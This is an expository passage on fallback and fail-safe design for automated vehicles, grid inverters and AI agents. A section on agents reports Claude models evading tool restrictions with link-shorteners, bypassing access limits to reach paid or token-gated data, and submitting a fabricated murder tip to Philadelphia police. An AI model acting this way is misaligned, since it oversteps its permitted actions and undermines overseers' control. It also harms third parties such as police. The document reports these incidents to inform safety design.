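*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a planner that always keeps one verified fail-safe trajectory for the car. At each step, the planner looks for a desirable trajectory that would still leave a fail-safe maneuver available at the next step. If it finds none in time, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous step. The planner has to look far enough ahead to cover the whole stop, which takes 5 seconds from 20 m/s at the braking rate of 4 m/s² used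 in the paper's evaluation. Planning for gentler braking would make the stop more comfortable, but the car would have to make fail-safe stops more often.

A fallback target can be a state in which the vehicle keeps moving. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model makes the driving decisions, and a verifier checks candidate actions until one passes. In parallel, the system computes a fail-safe solution that ends in an "invariably safe" state, one that stays safe indefinitely. On a highway, that can be following the car ahead using an adaptive cruise controller proven correct.

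If the system keeps a verified escape in memory, the backup controller itself doesn't need to be verified. It only has to suggest escapes, and when it fails to find a new one, the plant follows the stored one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) uses this design and accepts a sequence of commands only if it is permanently safe. The paper adds that a decision module can trivially ensure safety by rejecting everything new, so the module must also leave a good main controller in charge.

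Two papers address problems that remain difficult. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the description of the recoverable region as the limit on good switching logic, and constructs such regions at run time for several candidate backups. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex architecture to perception, where the learned and safety-oriented parts work together instead of only taking turns. This may prevent some needless fallbacks, but it probably also creates a new way for errors in the learned part to affect the safe part, which the designers then have to prevent.

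### The backup's proof also rests on a model

Each of these methods predicts what the plant will do under the backup, but the backup takes over when some model has stopped predicting well. Hobbs and colleagues say that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from that model. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 2 m/s² instead of 4. With a 0.5-second delay, the car now needs 110 meters to stop. If it kept only the 60 meters that the proof correctly gave for a dry road, it hits the obstacle at 14 m/s.

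A stored trajectory has the same weakness. The planner verified it a fraction of a second ago against a prediction of the road and the traffic, and that prediction may have left out the unexpected event.

A fallback with a low average failure rate can still fail often when it is needed. Suppose the battery's backup fails on one evening in a thousand, or 0.365 times a year. If all the failures fall on the two evenings a year when crews reroute the feeder and the backup is needed, it fails on 18 percent of those evenings. The term $\eta$ in the bound by Wan and colleagues, which covers failure of the fallback's certificate, can be misread in the same way. A designer needs the failure rate *given that the trigger has fired*, and ordinary operation provides little data on that.

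A simpler backup can assume less than the learned controller, but its assumptions can still fail. The learned controller relies on two years of patterns in demand and voltage. A droop curve, which sets the battery's power according to the measured voltage, relies mainly on the fact that discharging raises the voltage at the battery's terminals. That holds whichever end of the line is supplying power. But the curve also assumes that the battery's power doesn't affect the voltage too strongly. Suppose the curve changes power by $g$ megawatts for each percentage point of voltage, and each megawatt moves the voltage by $k$ points. If the inverter updates in steps and applies the curve in full each time, every step multiplies the remaining deviation by $-gk$, so the voltage settles only if $gk<1$. With $g=0.1$ and $k=4$, the product is 0.4 and the deviation soon dies away. Tonight the battery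 is next to the source, so $k$ is smaller still and the curve is stable. A different repair might leave the battery at the end of a much longer line, with $k=12$. The product would then be 1.2, and the power would swing further at each step until it reached the battery's limits.

Even tonight, stability alone doesn't make the curve safe. The curve absorbs power, which slightly lowers the voltage of the distant customers, whose voltage is already too low. A proof about the terminals can't show this because its constraint set doesn't include those customers.

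Designers can also widen the bounds. Hobbs and colleagues add a disturbance $w$ to the model and require the plant to stay safe for every value of $w$ in a set $W$. For the car, that could mean assuming braking of 2 m/s² at all times. With 60 meters of clear road and a 0.5-second delay, the permitted speed then falls from 20 to 14.5 m/s, even on dry roads. Allowing for ice at 1 m/s² lowers it to 10.5 m/s. Designers have to choose how severe a disturbance to allow for, and the bound holds only for the kinds of disturbance they thought of. For the feeder, $W$ would have to include supply from the other end, and an engineer who thought of that could also have covered it in the training data.

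Independent sensors can also help by revealing that the model is wrong. *Synergistic Simplex* notes that different algorithms or kinds of sensor share fewer failures than copies of the same one. For the battery, a voltmeter at the far end of the line would show what measurements at the terminals can't. But a sensor only reports the problem, and the controller still needs a safe action to take. Crenshaw's small test cars sometimes collided because the camera system misjudged their positions. The revised system gives a confidence level for each position, and a car stops when its position is too uncertain. The system now reports cars correctly at least 99 percent of the time, which is a large improvement, but at ten reports a second, a 1 percent error rate would still mean a wrong report every ten seconds on average. Stopping also works only because a small car in a laboratory can safely stop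 anywhere.

These replies reduce the number of things that have to be true for the backup to work, but none proves that it works in all conditions. Designers can list the assumptions behind the main controller and the backup, then look for any they share. In the battery's case, both depend on the same voltage sensor and neither accounts for the distant customers, and proving more about the droop curve won't fix either problem.

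### When no maneuver passes the check

*AutoAgent0* (2026) shows what a system might do when its decision logic has no safe option left. It adds a runtime layer to existing driving policies without retraining them. An independent detection module describes the scene, and a rule-based verifier scores each trajectory the policy proposes on criteria such as collisions, drivable area and progress. If none passes, a vision-language model picks from a library of fifteen maneuvers, such as creeping forward, reversing, or using the next lane to pass an obstacle. The system generates candidate trajectories for that maneuver, and the verifier checks them. If it rejects them all, the model receives the reasons and can choose again, up to a limit. If nothing has passed by then, the car brakes.

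The system resorts to that last braking maneuver only after it has run out of verified candidates. The maneuver doesn't have to pass the verifier's threshold, and the paper acknowledges that it lacks the assurance of a verified candidate. Even verified candidates have weaker backing than SanDRA's fail-safe solutions, because a passing score on a finite trajectory doesn't prove that the car will be safe afterward.

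The tests ran on simulated routes with rare and difficult situations. For one driving policy, the paper reports what each part of the system contributed:

| Configuration | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving policy alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the verifier, braking if nothing passes | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With improved scene detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery maneuvers as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
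| The same, but with the simulator's true scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

With good detection, unverified braking led to the fewest collisions. Adding verified recovery maneuvers let more routes succeed but nearly tripled the collisions, because a car that tries to get past a blockage meets more hazards than one that waits behind it. So braking isn't a bad choice just because it lacks a guarantee. But the collision rates are averages over whole routes, and they don't show how often braking works in the full system, where it is used only in cases that no other maneuver could handle. The last row suggests that perception is the main remaining weakness, and the verifier depends on perception as much as the maneuvers do.

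The simulator also paused while the vision-language model chose a recovery maneuver, which removed the delay that the braking calculation depends on. Choosing took a median of 4.18 seconds. A real car at 20 meters per second would travel 84 meters in that time and need another 50 to stop. *AutoAgent0* therefore does not claim real-time protection and says that a deployed version would need low-level safety control running independently of the language model.

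## Taking no action

*AutoAgent0* brakes as a last resort, which still requires a command to reach working brakes. Taking no action is simpler because the controller only has to stop issuing commands. The plant's behavior then depends on what its actuators do without new commands. Designers determine this when they choose the hardware, sometimes without realizing that they are also choosing a fallback.

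### Four ways of doing nothing

Many industrial valves use compressed air to push against a spring. If the air supply fails, the spring drives the valve fully open or fully closed, depending on how the engineers assembled it. Other valves lock in their last position. In a chemical plant, engineers usually want a cooling-water valve to fail open and a fuel valve to fail closed.

For the battery on the feeder, "no action" could mean any of these:

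| Variant | What the battery does | When it is suitable | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove power | The switch opens | The plant comes safely to rest without power | Something still needs holding, cooling or balancing |
| Set output to zero | The inverter stays connected at 0 megawatts | Zero is a neutral command and the inverter still obeys | Others were counting on the output |
| Hold the last output | It keeps discharging at, say, 0.5 megawatts | Readings have dropped out briefly | The last command was wrong, or its effect accumulates |
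| Refuse new commands while existing loops run | The inverter follows its droop curve with the last settings | A sound inner loop keeps the plant stable | The inner loop depends on whatever has failed |

The fourth variant is possible only if the learned controller adjusts a droop curve rather than setting the power directly. Similarly, software that reconfigures power grids can often fall back to taking no action because generators and protective relays keep regulating the grid without it.

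IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, makes comparable distinctions for motors. Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)* summarizes the three kinds of stop in the standard, which is published in Europe as EN 60204-1. A category 0 stop cuts the energy supply at once, so the motor coasts down or a mechanical brake stops it. A category 1 stop slows the motor along a ramp and then cuts the supply. A category 2 stop also slows the motor along a ramp but leaves it energized at standstill, with its position monitored.

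The stop category affects how much the machine moves after the stop begins. A spindle turning at 3,000 revolutions per minute makes another 1,500 turns if it coasts evenly to rest over a minute, but only 50 if the drive ramps it down evenly in two seconds. The equipment maker Schneider Electric warns people to stay out of the machine's zone of operation while it coasts. But a ramp needs a working drive, and the drive may be the part that has failed. According to the motor maker JVL, whose manual quotes the standard, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. Cutting power to a motor that holds up a load is dangerous unless a separate brake catches the load.

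### Plants that settle and plants that do not

Let $x$ be how far some quantity lies from its target, and let $u$ be how far the command differs from the one that would hold it there. Close to the target, many plants behave roughly like

$$\dot{x} = a x + b u,$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which $x$ changes. The sign of $a$ largely decides which null actions are safe.

If $a$ is negative, the plant settles under any constant command, though possibly at a bad value. For example, a heater stuck at full power might hold a room 30 degrees Celsius above the outdoor temperature, so on a 15-degree day the room would level off at 45 degrees. Zero output would be better in that case, but worse than full power in a hospital ward on a freezing night.

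If $a$ is zero, errors accumulate at a steady rate, as they do in the battery's charge. Holding full discharge through two minutes of missing readings drains less than one percentage point of charge, while an hour drains 25. Voltage responds so fast that even a brief hold is unsafe if the last command was wrong.

If $a$ is positive, every error feeds its own growth. Take a balancing robot whose center of mass sits a distance $\ell$ above its wheels. With the motors off, a small initial lean $\theta_0$ grows approximately as

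$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/\ell}\right),$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of one meter, a lean of 1 degree becomes 20 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. Removing power, commanding zero and holding the last motor command all end with the robot on the floor. Refusing new movement commands works well, because the balance loop keeps running and the robot stands where it is.

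How long an aircraft can safely fly without control inputs depends on its design. Many aircraft hold their speed and pitch for a while with the controls fixed, but a slight bank slowly steepens. If the bank doubles every 20 seconds, 2 degrees becomes 32 degrees in 80 seconds, which may be long enough for a pilot to take over. The F-16 is deliberately unstable in pitch at subsonic speeds, so its flight computer can't safely stop correcting even for a few seconds.

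The surroundings have to settle as well, which is the trouble with a car that stops in a traffic lane.

### The Blue Cut fire

Dropping to zero output can disrupt the grid when many plants do it at once, even if it looks harmless for one battery or solar plant. On August 16, 2016, many solar plants in Southern California went to zero together. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the continent's grid reliability standards, reconstructed why in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

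The Blue Cut fire had spread to a corridor of high-voltage lines. At 11:45 a.m. it caused a short circuit between two conductors of a 500-kilovolt line, and protective equipment cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds, as it should. The fault didn't disconnect any solar plant, but the plants' inverters still cut their output by 1,178 megawatts.

About 700 megawatts of that came from a misreading of frequency. The inverters tripped if they measured 57 hertz or less for 10 milliseconds. The true frequency of the western grid never fell below 59.867 hertz, but the fault had shifted and distorted the voltage wave, which confused the measurement. In a simple meter that counts how far the wave advances over a time $T$, a sudden phase shift of $\Delta\varphi$ degrees changes the reading by

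$$\Delta f = \frac{\Delta\varphi}{360^\circ \, T}.$$

Measured over one cycle, a sixtieth of a second, a backward phase shift of 18 degrees would by itself lower the frequency reading by 3 hertz, from 60 to 57.

Inverters supplying about another 450 megawatts stopped feeding current because of voltage, not frequency. They were set to stop whenever voltage went outside 90 to 110 percent of nominal, and to resume when it came back. NERC calls this momentary cessation. Roughly 100 megawatts more tripped on overcurrent protection after cessation had begun, for reasons the manufacturers hadn't yet found.

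Both main groups of inverters took a null action, but they resumed output differently. A tripped inverter typically waited five minutes to restart. The inverters in momentary cessation stayed connected and ramped up over about two minutes, which was still slow. NERC's task force simulated a fault that pushed about 7,200 megawatts of inverters below 90 percent voltage, and concluded that the inverters should restore their output within five seconds. A longer delay could bring frequency close to the level at which the grid automatically disconnects customers.

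Part of the cause was that manufacturers misread the "instantaneous trip" entry at 57 hertz in NERC's frequency table. They thought it required a generator to disconnect at that frequency, when it only allowed the generator to do so to protect itself. Many had also copied their settings from IEEE 1547, a standard written for generators under 10 megawatts on local distribution lines. One of its main aims was to prevent islanding, in which a generator keeps a section of line live after the utility has disconnected it, which can kill a repair crew. Stopping at the first sign of trouble was a sensible default for those small generators, but it had become outdated for large solar plants on the transmission grid, where everyone else depends on the output.

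The affected manufacturer agreed with the California grid operator that its inverters would wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency and two seconds on high frequency. A distortion that lasts a few hundredths of a second ends before either delay does, so it can't cause a trip. Momentary cessation is harder to change. One manufacturer estimated that 40 percent of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement.

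Rules requiring generators to ride through a disturbance, by staying connected and supporting the grid, were already being introduced. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had issued Order 828 on ride-through, according to National Law Review's *NERC Issues Recommendations on Inverter-related Solar Outages*. A 2018 revision of IEEE 1547 included minimum ride-through requirements, and in 2023 the commission ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for inverter-based plants. Generation losses still continued. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists four in 2024, each after a fault that protection had cleared normally. On March 25, the grid lost 1,046 megawatts of solar and wind power, nearly as much as in Blue Cut, and the May 20 loss included battery storage.

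Testing one inverter at a time will not reveal that a null action fails across a fleet. A useful test assumes that all units with the same settings stop at the same moment, since they are exposed to the same fault.

### When an earlier action is still unfolding

Calling inaction harmless means comparing it with some other course of events. Researchers who study side effects, the unintended changes an agent makes while pursuing its goal, penalize the agent for departing from a baseline, so they have had to define that comparison exactly.

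Victoria Krakovna and co-authors, in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), compared three baselines for measuring an agent's side effects. The simplest is the starting state, but an agent that tries to preserve it will also resist changes that other people make. The second is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. In their counterexample, an agent is rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so once the agent has its reward, it can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. The third baseline is reset at every step to what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, which removes the incentive to undo the rescue.

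Alexander Turner and co-authors also compare each action with doing nothing at that step, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalize changes in its ability to achieve them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the null action. If $a = \varnothing$, the two terms are equal, so the penalty is zero whatever is happening in the plant.

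Suppose a controller has opened a valve to fill a tank at 50 liters a minute, planning to close it later. The tank has room for another 2,000 liters when the trigger fires and the controller stops issuing commands. The valve stays open, and the tank overflows 40 minutes later. Doing nothing carries no penalty when measured from the present step. When measured from the beginning, the overflow is the controller's doing, because the valve would have stayed shut without the controller. But measuring from the beginning also leads the controller to put the vase back on the belt, so neither baseline gives the right answer in both cases.

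Krakovna and co-authors offer a partial solution. They project both branches forward under continued inaction, so the penalty for the overflow falls on the decision to open the valve. For fallback design, this amounts to the recoverability test from the previous section with the null action as the backup. The controller may start something only if the plant would stay safe if the controller then sent no further commands. The tank passes this test if a spring closes the valve after 30 minutes, but not if the valve stays where the last command left it.

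Adding a return spring can't make inaction safe in every system. An insulin pump can stop delivery, but it can't withdraw a dose already under the skin. Suppose a patient's glucose is 130 milligrams per deciliter, with two units of insulin still active that will each lower it by 40. Glucose is heading for about 50, which is dangerously low. Stopping the pump works too slowly to prevent this, so the patient has to eat something.

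### Software agents that stop halfway

An agent built on a language model may have to create an invoice, update a business record and notify the customer, each through a different online service. If the first request times out, the invoice may exist, it may not, or the service may have accepted the request but not yet acted on it. If the agent repeats the whole job, the customer may get two invoices. If it stops, the finished and unfinished steps stay as they are, and the customer may have an invoice that is missing from the business's records.

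Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, describe a way to work out what can still be done. The controller starts with a list of the states the services might be in and a model $f$ of how they respond. After each action $a_t$ and observation $o_{t+1}$, it keeps only the states that fit:

$$B_{t+1} = \{\, f(s,a_t) : s \in B_t,\ \mathrm{obs}(s,a_t) = o_{t+1} \,\}.$$

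The controller can query a service, send a request, wait, compensate for a step that allows it, or hand the task to an operator. A safety check rejects any action that would add a violation, such as a duplicate invoice, in any state still listed as possible, however improbable. A planner then looks up to six decisions ahead and chooses from the remaining actions the one with the best chance of leading to a completion it can certify. It can certify completion only if every remaining state meets the goal and no pending request could still spoil the result.

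If a query for the invoice returns "not found", no invoice is visible yet, but the original request may still be pending, so sending another would be unsafe. If the service guarantees that it acts within a minute, the controller can wait that long, query again and resend if the invoice is still missing. Some services use a label (an idempotency key) to recognize and ignore repeated requests, so the controller can resend immediately while the label is valid. If the service offers neither, a handoff may be the best option.

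Zhu and colleagues tested five policies on 37 simulated cases. When the controller stopped immediately, it certified 2 completions, both of which were certifiable before the policy did anything. Nine tasks had reached their goal by the deadline, so seven were finished but the controller couldn't certify them. It certified 28 completions with the planner and 28 with each of three simpler sets of rules. None of the five policies added a violation.

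Gathering evidence and continuing under the safety check produced most of the benefit, and planning added very little. The planner spent 188 fee units and took 9.5 seconds of computation, while one set of rules spent 192 and took 0.14 seconds. An earlier version of the planner did worse than the rules. In one case, its search looked further ahead along some options than others, so it kept waiting before it undid an old step and missed the deadline. Waiting is also a null action, and here it used up the time that the remaining steps needed.

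Advice from the planner made more difference to language models. Two small models each tried 29 cases, with the same safety check in place. When they saw the planner's recommended next step, they certified 30 of 58 completions, compared with 9 without it. Their false claims of completion fell from 218 to 76. The whole gain came from 8 of the 19 task families, and results were equal in the other 11.

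The researchers wrote these scenarios and gave the controller a full list of the ways each service might behave, which real services don't supply. If an observation fits none of the listed states, the controller reports a contradiction and stops. If the list omits a possibility that leaves no visible trace, the safety check can approve a harmful action. The method therefore suits interrupted tasks on familiar services much better than tasks on services that have changed without notice.

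### Agents that go on when they should stop

Companies that build such agents have begun to publish guidance on how they should behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) mostly sets out priorities for its model Claude to weigh, so that it can find the best action in situations that rules "might fail to anticipate". It also lists a few things Claude should never do. An agent can obey any list of prohibitions by doing nothing, but doing nothing is not always the best action, as the half-finished invoice shows, so a document of this kind leaves much to the model's judgment about when to stop.

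Microsoft's draft code puts more weight on stopping. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document about keeping people in control, meant to guide model development from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Such a rule is easy to apply before the agent takes its first irreversible step. After that, an agent that stops also needs permission to clean up, or a person to take over the rest of the task.

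Agents don't reliably stop at a restriction, though. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups Claude's unintended actions into four categories, two of which are workarounds. Claude got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic describes all the cases as having minimal real-world effects.

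One case in a third category, submitting a sensitive form, had a different cause, which was a gap in the list of forbidden actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". On a page about an unsolved killing, the model made up a tip and sent it to the police. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticized Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. A list of permitted actions, like the one for the data-center controller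 that loses its digital twin, would have blocked the form unless someone had specifically allowed it.

The workarounds are harder to prevent with better wording, because the model already had restrictions and treated them as obstacles. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that cybersecurity evaluations create "selection pressure towards persistence" and towards working around obstacles. Training that rewards only finished tasks probably has a similar effect, since an agent that stops early gets no reward.

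A designer who wants an agent to take no action therefore has to enforce this from outside the agent. Anthropic did so when it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. For an agent partway through a customer's task, it is usually better to revoke write permission but keep read permission. The agent can then still check whether the invoice exists, but only an operator or a separately checked recovery routine can make further changes.

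## Moving to a minimal-risk state

A controller that takes no action leaves the plant in whatever state it was in when the fallback was triggered. To reach a minimal-risk state, the controller has to keep operating until it has brought the plant to a stable condition that designers chose beforehand. Engineers have developed this idea furthest for road vehicles, and most of their vocabulary comes from J3016, the SAE International document that defines the levels of driving automation.

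### Who has to reach the condition

SAE International's *J3016* (2021) calls the moment-to-moment work of driving the dynamic driving task. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its designers built it for, which is roughly its validity envelope. Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves that domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or the vehicle goes to a minimal risk condition, which *J3016* defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. A standards reseller lists SAE International's *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026) as the current edition, but most of the literature still uses the 2021 wording.

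The levels differ in who performs the fallback:

| Level | Who drives | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | A person, with some assistance from level 1 up | The same person |
| 3 | The system, within its domain | A user who has to be ready to take over |
| 4 | The system, within its domain | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

According to the summary in Simmons & Simmons' *Level of Driving Automation*, the user of a level 3 car also decides whether and how it should go to a minimal risk condition.

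J3016 is less clear about whether a stop in a traffic lane counts as a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* notes that J3016 gives such a stop as an example of a "failure mitigation strategy", which J3016 distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition and leaves out of its scope. But under J3016 the condition can vary with the type and extent of the system's failure, so a stop in the lane could perhaps count when the system is badly damaged.

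An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that this flexibility undermines the levels. If the minimal risk condition is whatever a system can manage, any system that reliably stops the car reaches it, and every level 3 system becomes a level 4 system. The essay instead proposes separating the *attainable* condition, which is the best the system can do with its present faults, from the *expected* condition, which is the best a working system could do with this vehicle on this road.

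If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, no driver could reach a shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both attainable and expected. If a deer destroys the car's sensors, the car may still have to stop in its lane, but it is expected to reach the shoulder because the rest of the car could have got there. The automated driving system has therefore failed, even if stopping in the lane was the best it could do.

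The essay concedes that the line between the driving system and the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. The distinction is still useful to someone assessing a fallback, because without it a manufacturer could leave out a backup power supply and then describe the resulting stop in traffic as minimal risk.

### What each stopping place demands

ISO 23793-1 (2024) divides minimal risk maneuvers into traffic-lane stops and road-shoulder stops. The simplest is a straight stop, which needs little more than brakes but takes the car out of its lane on a bend. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 130 kilometers per hour needs 163 meters to stop. If it travels straight ahead for that distance on a gentle curve with a radius of 1,000 meters, it ends up about 13 meters to the side of its lane.

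Better stopping places demand more from the damaged vehicle:

| Where it stops | What must still work | What remains dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | Brakes | It may leave its lane, and traffic behind may hit it |
| In its lane | Brakes, steering and a view of the lane | Traffic behind may hit it |
| On the shoulder | All of that, a view to the side and rear, and some way to tell that the shoulder is wide enough and empty | Passing traffic, especially for anyone who gets out |
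| At an exit or parking place | Nearly everything, for several minutes | The drive there |

At 40 kilometers per hour, a car needs seven and a half minutes to reach an exit 5 kilometers away, but only nine seconds to stop in its lane. A badly damaged car may be unable to keep driving that long, so the most damaged cars tend to stop in the most dangerous places. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for hierarchies of conditions for this reason, so that a system that has lost some of its abilities still has a condition to aim for. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) similarly bases the choice on the state of both the vehicle and its environment.

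*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain* does not call a maneuver "minimal risk" unless the vehicle analyzes its surroundings first. In earlier work, some of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that this fallback can be unsafe under their assumptions.

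They also describe a case in which an automated car reaches a construction site it can't handle and calls a remote driver, but the connection fails halfway through. The remote driver can't stop the car properly, and the automated system is already outside the conditions it was built for. They propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated system on the vehicle could still bring it to an adequate stop by itself.

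### Moving again

*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) examines how a remote operator has to decide whether a stopped car should stay where it is, rejoin traffic or limp to a better place. Moving also has risks, because the connection may drop on the way, a damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers don't expect a stationary car to set off.

Whether the move is worthwhile depends largely on how long the car would otherwise stand there. Let $m$ be the chance that moving it causes a serious crash, and let $h_L$ and $h_S$ be the chance of a serious crash per minute while it stands in the lane and on the shoulder. If help takes $T$ minutes, the car should move when

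$$m < (h_L - h_S)\,T.$$

Suppose $m$ is 1 in 10,000. If a highway lane is more dangerous than the shoulder by 1 in 10,000 per minute, the car should move unless help will arrive within a minute. On a slow street, where the difference might be 1 in 100,000 per minute, the car can stay where it is if help will arrive within ten minutes. These figures are invented, and Kröger and Brettin's ranking of the options is also only illustrative, but they too treat a stop in a highway lane as far more urgent than one in town.

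They also report an argument that whether a minimal risk condition is acceptable depends on how often vehicles resort to it, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves it. Roughly, a fleet that makes $n$ such stops a year can expect $n(m + hT)$ serious crashes from them, where $m$ now includes the risk of the maneuver that leads to the stop. With 10,000 stops, the same $m$, a shoulder risk $h$ of 1 in 100,000 per minute and a wait $T$ of 20 minutes, the fleet can expect three serious crashes a year. Halving the wait would reduce that to two without any change to the car.

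The risk per minute can also rise while the car waits, for example when fog comes in or traffic speeds up after a jam. Kröger and Brettin found that a shoulder stop may not stay safe and that someone should end it as soon as possible. Their evidence is expert judgment. They listed nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk maneuver, chose five, and worked through the possible sequences in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. Some sequences left the operator with two unacceptable options, staying put or moving.

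As one remedy, they suggest keeping the car off any road where its fallback would end in an unacceptable position, even if it can drive there well. This is stricter than asking whether the car can stop, and it would probably rule out some long bridges and tunnels without shoulders.

### The rules in 2026

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways while the driver remains ready to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, or a severe failure occurs, the car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop in its lane, normally decelerating at no more than 4 m/s². The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, roughly the speed of congested traffic, where drivers expect cars ahead to stop. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted automated lane changes. Stopping in the lane is a much worse fallback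 at that speed, because the traffic behind may be moving just as fast.

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, which may have no driver. It describes the maneuver as minimizing risk by stopping the vehicle "in a safe condition". According to Kröger and Brettin, the vehicle may leave that condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. The regulation does not cover how to remove a vehicle whose fault persists, or what to do with one that has lost only part of its redundancy. ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires a person's involvement before the vehicle resumes.

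A 2026 amendment, European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds rules for automated valet parking and lifts the limit of 1,500 vehicles of a type per year for that use. Because these vehicles move at 30 kilometers per hour or less in parking areas, the rules can be more definite:

- A vehicle that recognizes damage or misuse goes directly to the minimal risk condition.
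- If it only *appears* to have left its domain, say because of a brief positioning error, and then confirms that it is still inside, it may carry on at once.
- It may leave the minimal risk condition if someone switches it to manual mode and drives it.

The second of these rules reduces needless stops, but it relies on the positioning system to confirm its own recovery.

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved a broader pair of rules. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the two share technical requirements. Countries write the Global Technical Regulation into their own law, while Regulation No. 185 lets them recognize each other's approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected entry into force in about a month, but No. 185 is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries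 of it on July 30, and it will be adopted only if no more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It therefore cannot be adopted before the end of January 2027.

These rules use the term *mitigated* risk condition, which is more modest because a risk can be mitigated without being minimized. They distinguish features that need a fallback user (ADSF-1) from features that don't (ADSF-2). An ADSF-1 feature must check that the user is ready before handing over control, and it goes to the mitigated risk condition if the user is unavailable or doesn't respond. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) argued that the same standard applies to both kinds of feature, which must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules.

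Draft guidance summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says the rules set out when a vehicle must reach a minimal-risk condition, but not how or where. Under the guidance, the vehicle should be stationary with its parking brake on. Examples of suitable places to stop include the current lane, the shoulder, a highway exit and the nearest parking spot. The experts also considered explaining how fallback differs between the two kinds of feature, but they recommended leaving that out until the next phase of work, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

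That vagueness affects what regulators learn from accidents and near misses. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a paper on incident reports from April, pointed out that manufacturers must report a vehicle that fails to reach the condition, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place, which the regulation doesn't define. The requirement also doesn't cover conflicts with other traffic while the vehicle is in the condition. On that reading, a car that stops just past a blind bend has reached the condition, and the regulator may never hear about it unless something hits it.

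The drafters amended the fallback requirements and the data-recording specifications in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. But in October, the United Kingdom still listed the definition of the minimal-risk condition and the resulting duties as open questions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' register of working papers. The United Kingdom also noted in another paper that the rules have no provisions for reactivating a system after a fault clears.

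China's standard GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, is more specific about the order of preference. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a level 3 car must be able to change lanes during the maneuver and must aim for the roadside. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The system can't be reactivated until someone restarts the powertrain. For level 4, the choices are a safe area, the roadside or the current lane, depending on the severity of the failure. The standard comes closer to the Stanford essay's expected condition than the UN guidance does, but its ranking is still based on the assumption that leaving the lane is safer than staying in it.

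### The Cruise crash

That assumption failed in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, ran into her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over. In a technical report that Cruise published in January 2024, the engineering firm Exponent found that the car dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7.7 miles per hour before it stopped again.

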